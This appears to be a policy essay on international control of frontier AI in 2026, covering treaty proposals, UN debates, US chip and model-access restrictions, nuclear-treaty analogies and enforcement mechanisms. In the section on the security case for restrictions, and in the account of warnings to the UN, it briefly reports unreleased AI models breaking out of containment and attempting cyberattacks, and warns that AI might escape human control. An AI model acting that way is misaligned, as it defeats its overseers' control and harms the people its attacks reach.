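On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. The first signatories came from 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and from the European Commission. Four days later the number of countries had risen to 26, but the United States and China were not among them, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

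Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has concentrated on domestic law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Such legislation could reassure other governments about American companies, but those governments would have no inspectors of their own and no vote.

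In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. China said its aims were practical cooperation, narrowing the AI gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinating national rules. Such a body could treat its members fairly equally because it would demand so little of them.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Who would inspect | Who would find a violation | Who would punish |
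|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's US–China version | Members, with action against outsiders too | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | The United States and China together | Any member able to act |
| Finnish–Norwegian call | Nobody until governments adopt rules | Independent evaluators, perhaps a new institution | Left open | Left open |
| Amodei's plan | Frontier developers under American law | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | The US government | The US government |
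| China's 2025 proposal | Governments that choose to join | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The proposals that many governments already support leave the two hardest columns empty. This makes them easier to sign and postpones the dispute over selective enforcement until after states have joined.

### The Security Council debate

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. The next day France, which held the Security Council presidency, convened a high-level meeting on AI and international security.

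The American executives who spoke there wanted stricter controls on AI than their government did. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes them as pleading with the UN to set controls on their own technology. They warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves and escape human control, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and reporting incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways for states to assess frontier models. Such a ban would not require the leaders to give up anything they admit to wanting, so it would be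 a weak test of whether they accept equal treatment.

The United States rejected international controls on AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned of major powers using their dominance of AI for "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Fu also wanted more open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies. Liberia's ambassador argued that a technology affecting war and sovereignty was plainly the Council's business, but opposed both too much and too little regulation.

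In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese state news agency, 尚 and 谭 (2026) write that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said rapid progress was no reason to pause. France's foreign minister wanted states to write common rules within the UN. Russia's representative said each state should decide on its own controls, a position closer to that of the United States than to that of France.

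China spoke more favourably of shared governance than the United States did, but it committed itself to little. None of Fu's reported proposals would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre. A trailing state gives up less by calling for shared governance than the leader would, and the call appeals to developing countries that resent controls on technology. The debate is good evidence that the United States would currently refuse a binding regime, but much weaker evidence that China would accept one.

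### The argument for negotiating from a larger lead

Some Americans want an agreement with China, but only after the United States has moved further ahead in AI. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026), a column in a Pakistani newspaper, says "US policymakers" want to extend the American lead by up to two years before negotiating, and its subheading attributes this view to Washington as a whole. But several of the column's main sentences appear almost word for word in an earlier article that it does not credit, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published on 24 September 2026. Chris McGuire, who wrote that article, led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. The argument is therefore a former official's advice, and the column is poor evidence that the Trump administration has adopted it.

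McGuire estimates that American companies are six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones, a lead small enough for China to believe it can win. He argues that rivals have usually signed strategic arms treaties when they were roughly equal. START, for example, set identical limits for both sides. The only exceptions came when one side concluded that it could not win and accepted a bad deal to avoid a worse one. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, because Mikhail Gorbachev had decided his country could not afford to continue the arms race. McGuire concludes that the United States should first convince China that it cannot catch up.

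In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) start from the opposite premise, that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They would also use economic pressure, by threatening to throttle trade, but their goal is limits that bind both countries.

McGuire's history is accurate about the treaties it covers, but it covers only a few, and it leaves out an important one because it is limited to two-party agreements. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet than Britain and the United States. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. A trailing state may sign an unequal deal and then abandon it when its position improves.

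If the United States gained four months on China every year, it would need six years to extend its lead by two, and both countries would keep building riskier systems in the meantime. A larger lead would also give the United States less reason to accept limits, if Emery-Xu and colleagues are right about how states behave when they expect to win.

### Three tiers of country

The United States has made its own rules about who may have advanced AI. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule that divided countries into three tiers for buying AI chips.

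| Tier | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted purchases |
| Second | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Brazil | A cap of about 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| Third | About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran | Sales generally refused |

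Companies in the second tier could buy more if they met security conditions, and governments could raise their country's cap by making an agreement with Washington. The tiers did not simply follow alliances, since the second tier included Poland, a NATO member, and Israel, one of America's closest partners. The rule also split the European Union, with ten members in the first tier and 17 in the second.

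The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have hampered American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". This was an unusual official admission that unequal treatment harms diplomatic relations, though the administration had a political motive to criticise its predecessor's rule.

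Countries were still treated unequally after the withdrawal. Washington negotiated large chip sales with individual buyers, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Countries could at least learn from the published tiers where they stood and how they could buy more, but they cannot learn this from individual deals.

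A newer US rule restricts chips according to who uses them as well as where they are. Chinese companies had been able to rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A data-centre owner in Malaysia may need a US licence to serve a Chinese customer, although Malaysia had no vote on the rule. The Business Times reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to chips in foreign data centres.

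### The June 2026 cut-off

A government can cut off access to an AI model almost at once, whereas chip controls take months to have an effect. In 2026 Anthropic announced that it would extend access to Claude Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Washington later lifted the restrictions on both companies, and concludes that many countries can use frontier AI only as long as Washington allows it.

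The cutoff applied to all foreigners but not to Americans. Allies lost access along with rivals, even an ally that had done nothing wrong and had just received permission to use the model. Winter-Levy expects further restrictions if AI advances quickly, perhaps with separate tiers of access, and advises other countries to find some part of the supply chain that they control.

### Voluntary commitments for American companies

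The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments for its own AI companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, calls for internal safety controls, an oversight team and outside audits. Mahmood points out that it does not legally compel the signatories to act. Reuters reported that the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

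The contrast is striking, but critics can overstate it. American companies also have to obey export controls, which lose them foreign sales. The order delaying GPT-5.6 kept the model from the American public too. Washington has constrained its companies when it saw an immediate security reason, but it has made no general promise to do so that other governments could check or enforce. From a foreign government's perspective, the most dangerous work can continue in California under voluntary audits, while its own hospitals or banks may suddenly lose access to what that work produces.

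### The security case for restrictions

There is a serious case for governments acting alone, because a treaty takes years to negotiate and a government that learns of a dangerous capability may have only days to respond. Nobody can recall a model once a rival has copied it, and even ordinary access can help a rival improve its own models, since developers can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Salib and Goldstein note that unreleased models had broken out of the closed systems meant to contain them and attempted cyberattacks. Mahmood mentions attempts to use Claude for research on biological weapons. In such circumstances, a government might reasonably close access to all foreigners first and readmit its partners later.

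Chip controls also have some chance of working. Mahmood estimates that China produces about 4 percent as much AI computing power as America does, and says that China gets most of the computing power it uses from smuggled or remotely accessed American chips. If that is right, the November rule addresses a real gap. Different treatment can also reflect real differences in risk, because some governments police re-exports better than others and some buyers have closer ties to foreign armed forces.

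This argument justifies controls better than it justifies keeping the reasons for them secret. Without an explanation, a partner that lost access to Mythos in June could not tell whether the reason was a security emergency or commercial advantage. The argument also depends on the leader handling the technology safely at home, which restrictions on foreigners do nothing to ensure.

### From export policy to treaty enforcement

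Through these restrictions, the United States decides what its companies may sell, as every government does to some extent. This is not selective enforcement in the strict sense, because a country that cannot buy chips has not necessarily broken a promise, and nobody has found that it did. Under a treaty, the buyer and the seller would have accepted the same rule, and breaking it would lead to a penalty.

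The United States could use export controls to enforce a treaty against most countries, because it can stop chips and models from reaching them. Very few countries could do anything comparable to the United States. American export policy can also change within weeks, and friendly governments cannot count on exemptions. An agreement that relied on these controls for its penalties would have both problems unless it limited Washington's discretion.

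There is much less evidence on how often the United States would punish comparable violations by friends and rivals. Researchers would have to look at how it punishes breaches of its export rules. In 2018 the Commerce Department barred American suppliers from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had violated a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Trump intervened during trade talks with China, and the department lifted the ban in exchange for a $1 billion fine and other conditions. Political leniency in this case benefited a company from a rival country, contrary to a simple forecast that Washington will always favour its allies.

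Export policy also cannot show how the United States would behave under a treaty that restricted its own AI development. Today it loses little by ignoring complaints from countries that buy its chips. If it treated Chinese companies unfairly under a treaty with China, Beijing could expel American inspectors or resume AI training that the treaty forbids. That threat might make Washington more careful towards China, but it would not protect smaller members, which could not retaliate in a comparable way.

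## Claims to peaceful technology and the charge of kicking away the ladder

Countries that cannot retaliate against a technological leader often claim a right to the technology instead. The best-known basis for such a claim is Article IV of the NPT, whose meaning governments have disputed since negotiating the treaty. In September 2026, many governments made similar claims about AI at the United Nations, although no treaty contains an equivalent clause for AI. Some critics go further and accuse the leaders of kicking away the ladder, meaning that they forbid others to use the same means they used to advance.

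### Whether Article IV covers enrichment

Goodman (2026) points out in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* that Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, rather than creates, the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. States already had this right as sovereigns, and the treaty makes its exercise subject to their other treaty duties. Members also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

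The article does not mention uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Iran says the right includes enrichment. In a working paper of 19 March 2026, it wrote that members must uphold the right "without any condition or discrimination" (quoted in Pandey 2026, *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?*). It cited the final documents of the 1985, 2000 and 2010 review conferences in support. The treaty's non-aligned members also hold that each state has a sovereign right to choose its own policy on making nuclear fuel.

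The United States reads the article more narrowly. As Pandey notes, it told a 2005 review conference that the right was not "unconditional". Ford (2009), in *Obama's chance to set things straight on Nuclear Technology Rights*, argues that the right covers nuclear energy itself, not whatever technology a state might want for producing it. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, agree that the treaty contains no such guarantee.

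The negotiating record partly supports each side. According to Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department for 30 years, American negotiators told other governments that the treaty would not prohibit enrichment under safeguards. The Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. Several countries proposed amendments that would have spelled out rights to fuel technology and obliged others to supply fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them.

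The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished liberties from claims. A state has a liberty to do something if it has no duty to refrain, and a claim to something if somebody else has a duty to provide or allow it. On this evidence, an NPT member in good standing has a liberty to enrich uranium under safeguards, but no claim that anyone sell it centrifuges.

Whether Iran kept that liberty after hiding its enrichment work is a separate question. Goodman argues that once a state has broken its safeguards, its safeguarded work should no longer be presumed peaceful. That is reasonable, but Article IV does not specify who decides when a state has lost its standing, or how the state could regain it. In practice the IAEA's Board and the Security Council decide, so states that argue over these rights end up arguing over who enforces them.

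The narrow reading can also produce a double standard if the United States applies it only to some countries. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all enrich uranium without American objection. Sokolski and Squassoni support the American stand against enrichment in Iran, but a note introducing their article raises the question of whether that stand was a one-off, since the US energy secretary suggested in April 2025 that Washington might help Saudi Arabia enrich. If it did, the United States could hardly argue that enrichment was unacceptable in itself, and would have to base its case against Iran on Iran's violations.

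### Supplier groups and the parallel clauses

Exporting states formed the Zangger Committee in 1971 to agree on which nuclear exports require safeguards under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules go further than the treaty and also cover equipment with both civilian and military uses. The non-aligned countries object to what they call "politically motivated restrictions" on peaceful nuclear energy.

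Goodman finds little empirical evidence that these controls infringe anyone's rights. The IAEA's annual spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50 percent more than inflation and growth in population and membership would explain. Over the same period, the number of countries with nuclear power rose from six to more than 30. These figures are good evidence that suppliers shared reactors and medical uses widely, but they don't resolve the complaint about enrichment, which suppliers withhold on purpose. When President George W. Bush offered reliable fuel supplies in 2004 to countries that renounced enrichment, some suspected an attempt to take away a right.

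The Biological Weapons Convention (Article X) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (Article XI) contain similar promises of exchange and require members to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development. The chemical convention also bars members from maintaining trade restrictions incompatible with their obligations under it. Exporting states nevertheless coordinate controls on chemicals, pathogens and related equipment through the Australia Group, an informal body founded in 1985. Iran and other critics have long called this discriminatory. India, which had shared many objections to supplier clubs, joined the group in 2018.

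The chemical and biological weapons conventions ban the weapons for everyone, so their development clauses, unlike Article IV of the NPT, do not compensate any country for a lower status. An AI agreement that set the same limits for every country could include a similar clause as reassurance. But the nuclear, chemical and biological clauses have all coexisted with export controls for decades, and an AI clause with the same wording would probably do little for a country that could not buy chips.

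### Claims about AI at the UN in September 2026

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's UN General Assembly meetings, compared with three in 2017.

India made the claim closest to Article IV. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models and deciding how to use them, according to IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). In Hohfeld's terms, this right is mainly a liberty. Jaishankar also acknowledged that misuse of AI could worsen bias, and nothing in the reported speech excludes safety rules that apply equally to everyone.

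Nigeria's statement was more defiant. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Vice President Kashim Shettima told the Assembly on behalf of President Bola Tinubu. *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (Premium Times, 2026) compares AI to a knife that can kill in an assailant's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and attributes much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between countries. The comparison fits misuse better than accidents, because a knife does not act without a user. Like Jaswant Singh in his essay on the bomb, Nigeria objected to privilege while asking for a share of it. Elsewhere in the speech, it demanded two permanent African seats on the Security Council, with a veto for as long as the veto exists.

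Pakistan was more open to limits. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that humans must keep control over the speed and nature of future AI capabilities. But he warned that if a few states set the pace while restrictions held others back, a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion, which he called "a new form of gatekeeping" (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

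*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, as saying that AI would affect every state and therefore needed "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa wanted Africa to have a stake in the rules. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister said developing countries should not simply receive standards they had not adequately helped to write.

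A treaty could satisfy some of these governments and not others. A vote for every member would largely meet Barbados's demand but would not help Bangladesh, which asked for technology transfer and affordable access. A promise to share models might suit Bangladesh but not India, which wants to develop its own. Developing countries also disagree about regulation. Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI, while Argentina's president rejected regulating in advance. The wish for national capacity also extends to richer countries. President Emmanuel Macron of France said every region should have its own computing power and language models, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

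### The legal basis and public opinion

A state does not need a treaty to give it the liberty to develop AI. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed", so a state may generally do what international law does not forbid. India can therefore train models as it likes today. If it joined a treaty that limited training, it would give up part of this liberty unless the treaty preserved it.

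A claim to other countries' chips or models is much weaker. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development in 1986 by 146 votes to one, with the United States opposed, but the declaration is not binding. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights binds its members and recognises a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, but this right belongs to individuals, and it is hard to derive from it a duty to sell a particular chip to a particular country. World trade rules restrict export bans but make an exception for national security. China challenged the American chip controls under these rules in December 2022, and the United States replied that national security was not a matter for the World Trade Organization to review.

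Some survey evidence bears on these claims, but only indirectly. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In India, 89 percent trusted their own country. Across all 25 countries, a median of 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China, which is discouraging for any agreement that Washington and Beijing would run together. But Pew did not ask whether people would accept international limits on AI, or whether every country had a right to build its own models.

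### From List to Chang

The German economist Friedrich List made the original charge of ladder-kicking in *The National System of Political Economy* (1841). Britain had built its industries behind tariffs and shipping laws, and then urged free trade on countries whose factories could not yet compete. List compared this to someone who reaches the top and "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up". He wanted temporary protection for young industries, and free trade later among countries that had caught up. He did not recommend this protection for tropical countries, which he thought should keep exporting crops in exchange for manufactured goods.

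Ha-Joon Chang, a South Korean economist, applied the argument to the modern world in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002). He showed that the United States taxed manufactured imports at 40 to 50 percent in the 1870s, and that Switzerland and the Netherlands industrialised for decades with little or no patent protection. Rich countries later used loan conditions and trade rules to discourage such policies in poor ones. As developing countries adopted the recommended policies, their growth in income per person fell from about 3 percent a year in 1960–1980 to about 1.5 percent in 1980–2000.

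The economic historian Douglas Irwin objected that Chang had studied countries that became rich without checking whether others had used the same policies and stayed poor. Some Latin American countries also had high tariffs in the nineteenth century, with worse results. Chang's history is therefore better evidence that rich countries told others not to use policies they had used themselves than that tariffs made them rich. That supports a charge of hypocrisy, but showing that rich countries did harm would also require showing that the forbidden policies would have worked.

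### The AI version

Ahmad (2026), in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, compares American restrictions on AI with Pakistan's experience of American nuclear sanctions. Ahmad argues that the United States leased its nuclear expertise rather than really sharing it, and kept the power to withdraw access. Ahmad sees the same arrangement in American chip controls and in the cut-off of foreign access to AI models in June 2026. This complaint is more about dependence than ladder-kicking, because recipients can use the technology until the supplier withdraws it.

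Gomes comes closer to List's argument. Many countries have no chips suitable for training large models, and only 30 have public cloud regions that offer AI chips. For the rest, the most practical route is to download a model that someone else has trained and adapt it on ordinary servers. A ban on publishing models would close that route while leaving the largest companies free to use their own. Gomes accepts that publishing a model also lets anyone remove its safeguards, so a ban would have a real safety reason too.

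China could also gain from the argument. Liao Fan, who directs an institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants countries to monitor AI misuse through arrangements inspired by nuclear nonproliferation, but also urges regulators not to use national security to restrict other countries' "legitimate development rights", according to ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026). American chip controls are the obvious target, and they most affect China, the world's second AI power.

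### How a limit on capability reaches more countries

Whether a limit would block latecomers depends partly on what it measures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continues, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today will need only 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²³, in three years. The last column below shows how long 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed, which cost roughly $30 million in 2025, would take to train the model.

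| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1 month |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 5 days |

A limit of 10²⁶ operations would bind very few countries today. If it stayed fixed, it would still bind few in three years, but it would allow much more dangerous models, because 10²⁶ operations would then achieve what takes about 2 × 10²⁸ now. To hold capability constant, the agency would have to lower the limit to 4.6 × 10²³ over those three years. That is less than a twentieth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk, a threshold Gomes describes. The limit would then affect any country with a medium-sized data centre.

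The result depends on the rate of progress. If efficiency only tripled each year, the same capability would need 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations after three years, or about six weeks on the same chips. Leading companies may keep their best methods secret, so developers elsewhere might improve more slowly. But at any plausible rate, the computation required would keep falling. If a government signed an agreement because it seemed to concern only American and Chinese companies, its own universities could be covered within a few years.

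### Where the limit stands matters more than how many it binds

A limit that applies to many countries does not necessarily kick away the ladder. Suppose the leading country's best model scores 100 on a capability scale and improves by 20 points a year, while a follower's scores 40 and improves by 15.

| Rule | Leader after six years | Follower after six years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 220 | 130 | 90 |
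| Limit of 120 for everyone | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Limit of 60, but existing models exempt | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Limit of 60, with no exemptions | 60 | 60 | 0 |

A limit just above the current frontier stops the leader first, after one year, and lets the follower catch up. This is the best reply to the charge of kicking away the ladder, and it holds as long as the agency doesn't move the limit. The charge is justified in the third row, where the leader keeps models that the follower is never allowed to build. MIRI's draft treaty is closest to this case, because it would let developers keep running existing models above its threshold.

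Even there the gap is smaller than it would be with no limit. A follower that cares mainly about its position relative to the leader might prefer the unfair agreement, while one that cares about its hospitals and factories might prefer to reach 130. The example also assumes that the follower keeps improving under a limit. If export controls on chips stopped it at 40, an equal limit of 120 would allow it to improve further, but it would be unable to do so.

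### Exposure and access

Another reply is that poorer countries have the most to lose from AI accidents that they cannot prevent. The News International reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, warned the Security Council of a danger that "none can contain alone". Nigeria has nearly 3 percent of the world's people. If it received 0.3 percent of the gains from frontier AI but suffered harm in proportion to its population, it would have reason to want stricter limits than the United States does. The 0.3 percent is an assumption, and cheaper medicine or better schools might be worth more to Nigerians than their share of the profits suggests. Still, few of the countries that complained about exclusion have frontier developers whose work a limit would stop.

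Exposure to risk is also a reason for giving these countries a vote. Dar told the Security Council that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". Leaders who cite the danger to poorer countries as a reason for limits can hardly ignore those countries when deciding how strict the limits should be.

Another reply is that countries can share in the benefits of AI without developing frontier models, just as most countries use nuclear medicine without enriching uranium. Dunya News cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade under the right conditions. The World Bank says the gains for developing countries depend on closing gaps in electricity, internet connections and skills. Closing these gaps does not require a training run of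 10²⁶ operations, so a limit on frontier models is probably not the main obstacle for most poor countries.

This reply depends on access being reliable. Bush's offer of nuclear fuel aroused suspicion partly because a supplier can stop deliveries, and the June cut-off showed that a government can withdraw an AI model even faster. A country that runs a downloaded model on its own computers is safer from a cut-off than one that rents access from an American company, but its use of the model is harder for others to monitor. Schemes for sharing AI's benefits would have to deal with this conflict, since the most dependable access is also the hardest to revoke if a country misuses it.

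## Automatic triggers and political discretion in treaty enforcement

An automatic trigger is a treaty provision that imposes a penalty after a defined event unless someone acts to stop it. In principle, triggers could make countries that rely on foreign chips or models safer, because a supplier could cut them off only after an event the treaty had named in advance. They could also make enforcement fairer by imposing the same penalty on a great power's ally for the same event. Ordinarily an ally escapes punishment if its friends do nothing, but under a trigger they have to intervene to protect it, and other governments can see them do it.

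Suppose an AI treaty automatically suspended chip sales to any member with an undeclared data centre. Governments that wanted to protect a member could still decide that the evidence of a violation was too weak, waive the penalty, or rewrite the rule to exclude that kind of data centre. If the trigger were designed to block one of these routes, they might just use another.

### The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran

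In July 2015 the Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps under that year's nuclear deal. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions without facing a Russian veto, so Resolution 2231 made their return automatic unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any participant in the deal could start the process by notifying the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief, which any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto.

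France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that on 19 September four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* dates the return of the sanctions to 28 September.

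The mechanism prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but the three European governments could still decide whether and when to use it. France told the Council that Iran had stopped keeping its commitments in 2019. The Europeans triggered the mechanism six years later, about seven weeks before their power to restore the sanctions was due to expire. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran cooperated with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and negotiated seriously.

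No independent body had to find a violation first. The British representative said the process required only that a participant give notice of what it believed to be significant non-performance. In this case IAEA reports supported the accusation, but a government with much weaker evidence could have used the same procedure. The United States had tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, the United States argued that the resolution gave it a fixed right to start the process, whatever it had done about the deal. Almost all the other Council members disagreed, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

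The snapback was also one-sided, because Iran faced a penalty for breaking the deal but the United States faced none for abandoning it.

Russia and China refused to accept the return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025. According to Security Council Report (2025), they and Iran argued that the Europeans had sided with the United States after it left the deal, had kept some of their own sanctions on Iran, and had not exhausted other remedies. China, Iran and Russia's *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025) called the attempt to restore the sanctions "legally and procedurally flawed". Russia said in a statement published by Iran Watch that the attempt created no obligations for other UN members. Some analysts expected Moscow and Beijing to obstruct the committee and expert panel that would oversee the sanctions. Both had an interest in trading with Iran, and the resolution named no court that could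 settle the dispute. The reversed vote could therefore restore the sanctions in law without making Iran's most important partners apply them.

### The Glenn Amendment and the tests of 1998

The Glenn Amendment, an American law from 1977 that took its current form in 1994, came closer to treating two violators alike. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*, it requires the president to impose sanctions "forthwith" on any non-nuclear-weapon state that he determines has detonated a nuclear device. India announced tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and President Clinton signed the determination on 13 May. Pakistan announced tests on 28 and 30 May, and he signed an identical one on 30 May.

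Both countries lost most American aid, arms sales and government credit. American banks could no longer lend to their governments, and the US government had to oppose loans to them from bodies such as the World Bank. The president could have delayed the penalties by up to 30 days on national security grounds, but did not do so for either country. The law gave him no power to waive them on his own.

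This worked largely because both governments had announced what they had done. The annual certifications that allowed aid to Pakistan before 1990 concerned a secret programme, which left presidents much more discretion. Even a test can be ambiguous. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the South Atlantic. A White House panel judged that it was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many intelligence analysts suspected an Israeli test. An earlier version of the Glenn Amendment was already in force, so a different conclusion could have obliged President Carter to sanction Israel, a close partner.

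The choice of event also favoured some states. The law borrows its definition of a nuclear-weapon state from Article IX(3) of the NPT, so the French and Chinese tests in 1995 and 1996 brought no penalty. A country that built an arsenal without testing or receiving a complete device would also avoid the penalty.

The law said nothing about ending the sanctions, so Congress began rewriting it within two months:

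| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 14 July 1998 | Congress exempts farm credits until September 1999 |
| 21 October 1998 | Congress lets the president waive some sanctions for a year |
| 1 December 1998 | Clinton uses this power for both countries |
| October 1999 | Congress allows waivers without a time limit, and Clinton uses them more widely for India |
| 22 September 2001 | President George W. Bush waives the remaining nuclear sanctions on both |

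American farmers prompted the first exception, which became law the day before Pakistan closed a tender for 365,000 tons of wheat. The later waivers had more to do with diplomacy. The White House's *Easing of Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (1998) described the first of them as a response to steps on nonproliferation by both countries. In October 1999, India regained seven kinds of programme and Pakistan only two. A military coup in Pakistan that month had triggered a separate ban on aid, so the difference was not simply favouritism. The last waiver came 11 days after the September 11 attacks, when Washington needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

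The sanctions therefore began on equal terms and ended when American interests changed, much as politics influenced the length of IMF suspensions in Africa. But Congress had to vote for each new waiver power and the president had to use it publicly, whereas in the 1970s and 1980s officials could protect Israel and Pakistan by avoiding an awkward finding.

### Twenty years of EU deficit rules

The European Union has repeatedly tried to make its budget penalties harder to avoid. Its members are supposed to keep their deficits at or below 3 percent of GDP, and those that use the euro can be fined if they fail to correct a larger deficit. Originally, finance ministers meeting in the Council of the EU had to vote for each step towards a penalty. In 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended that the ministers declare that France and Germany had done too little about their deficits,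 but on 25 November the proposal failed to win the required majority. The ministers then announced that they were putting both procedures on hold and relying on new promises from the two governments.

The Commission sued. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) summarises the ruling, which annulled the announcement because the ministers had suspended the procedures on grounds the rules did not allow and had changed their earlier recommendations without a Commission proposal. But the court also held that a failed vote was not a decision that anyone could challenge. Ministers could not rewrite the rules halfway through a case, but they could still protect France and Germany by declining to vote for the next step. Germany's finance ministry welcomed the ruling, saying "There is no automatism", according to Arab News' *Court Annuls EU Ministers’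 Deficit Decision*.

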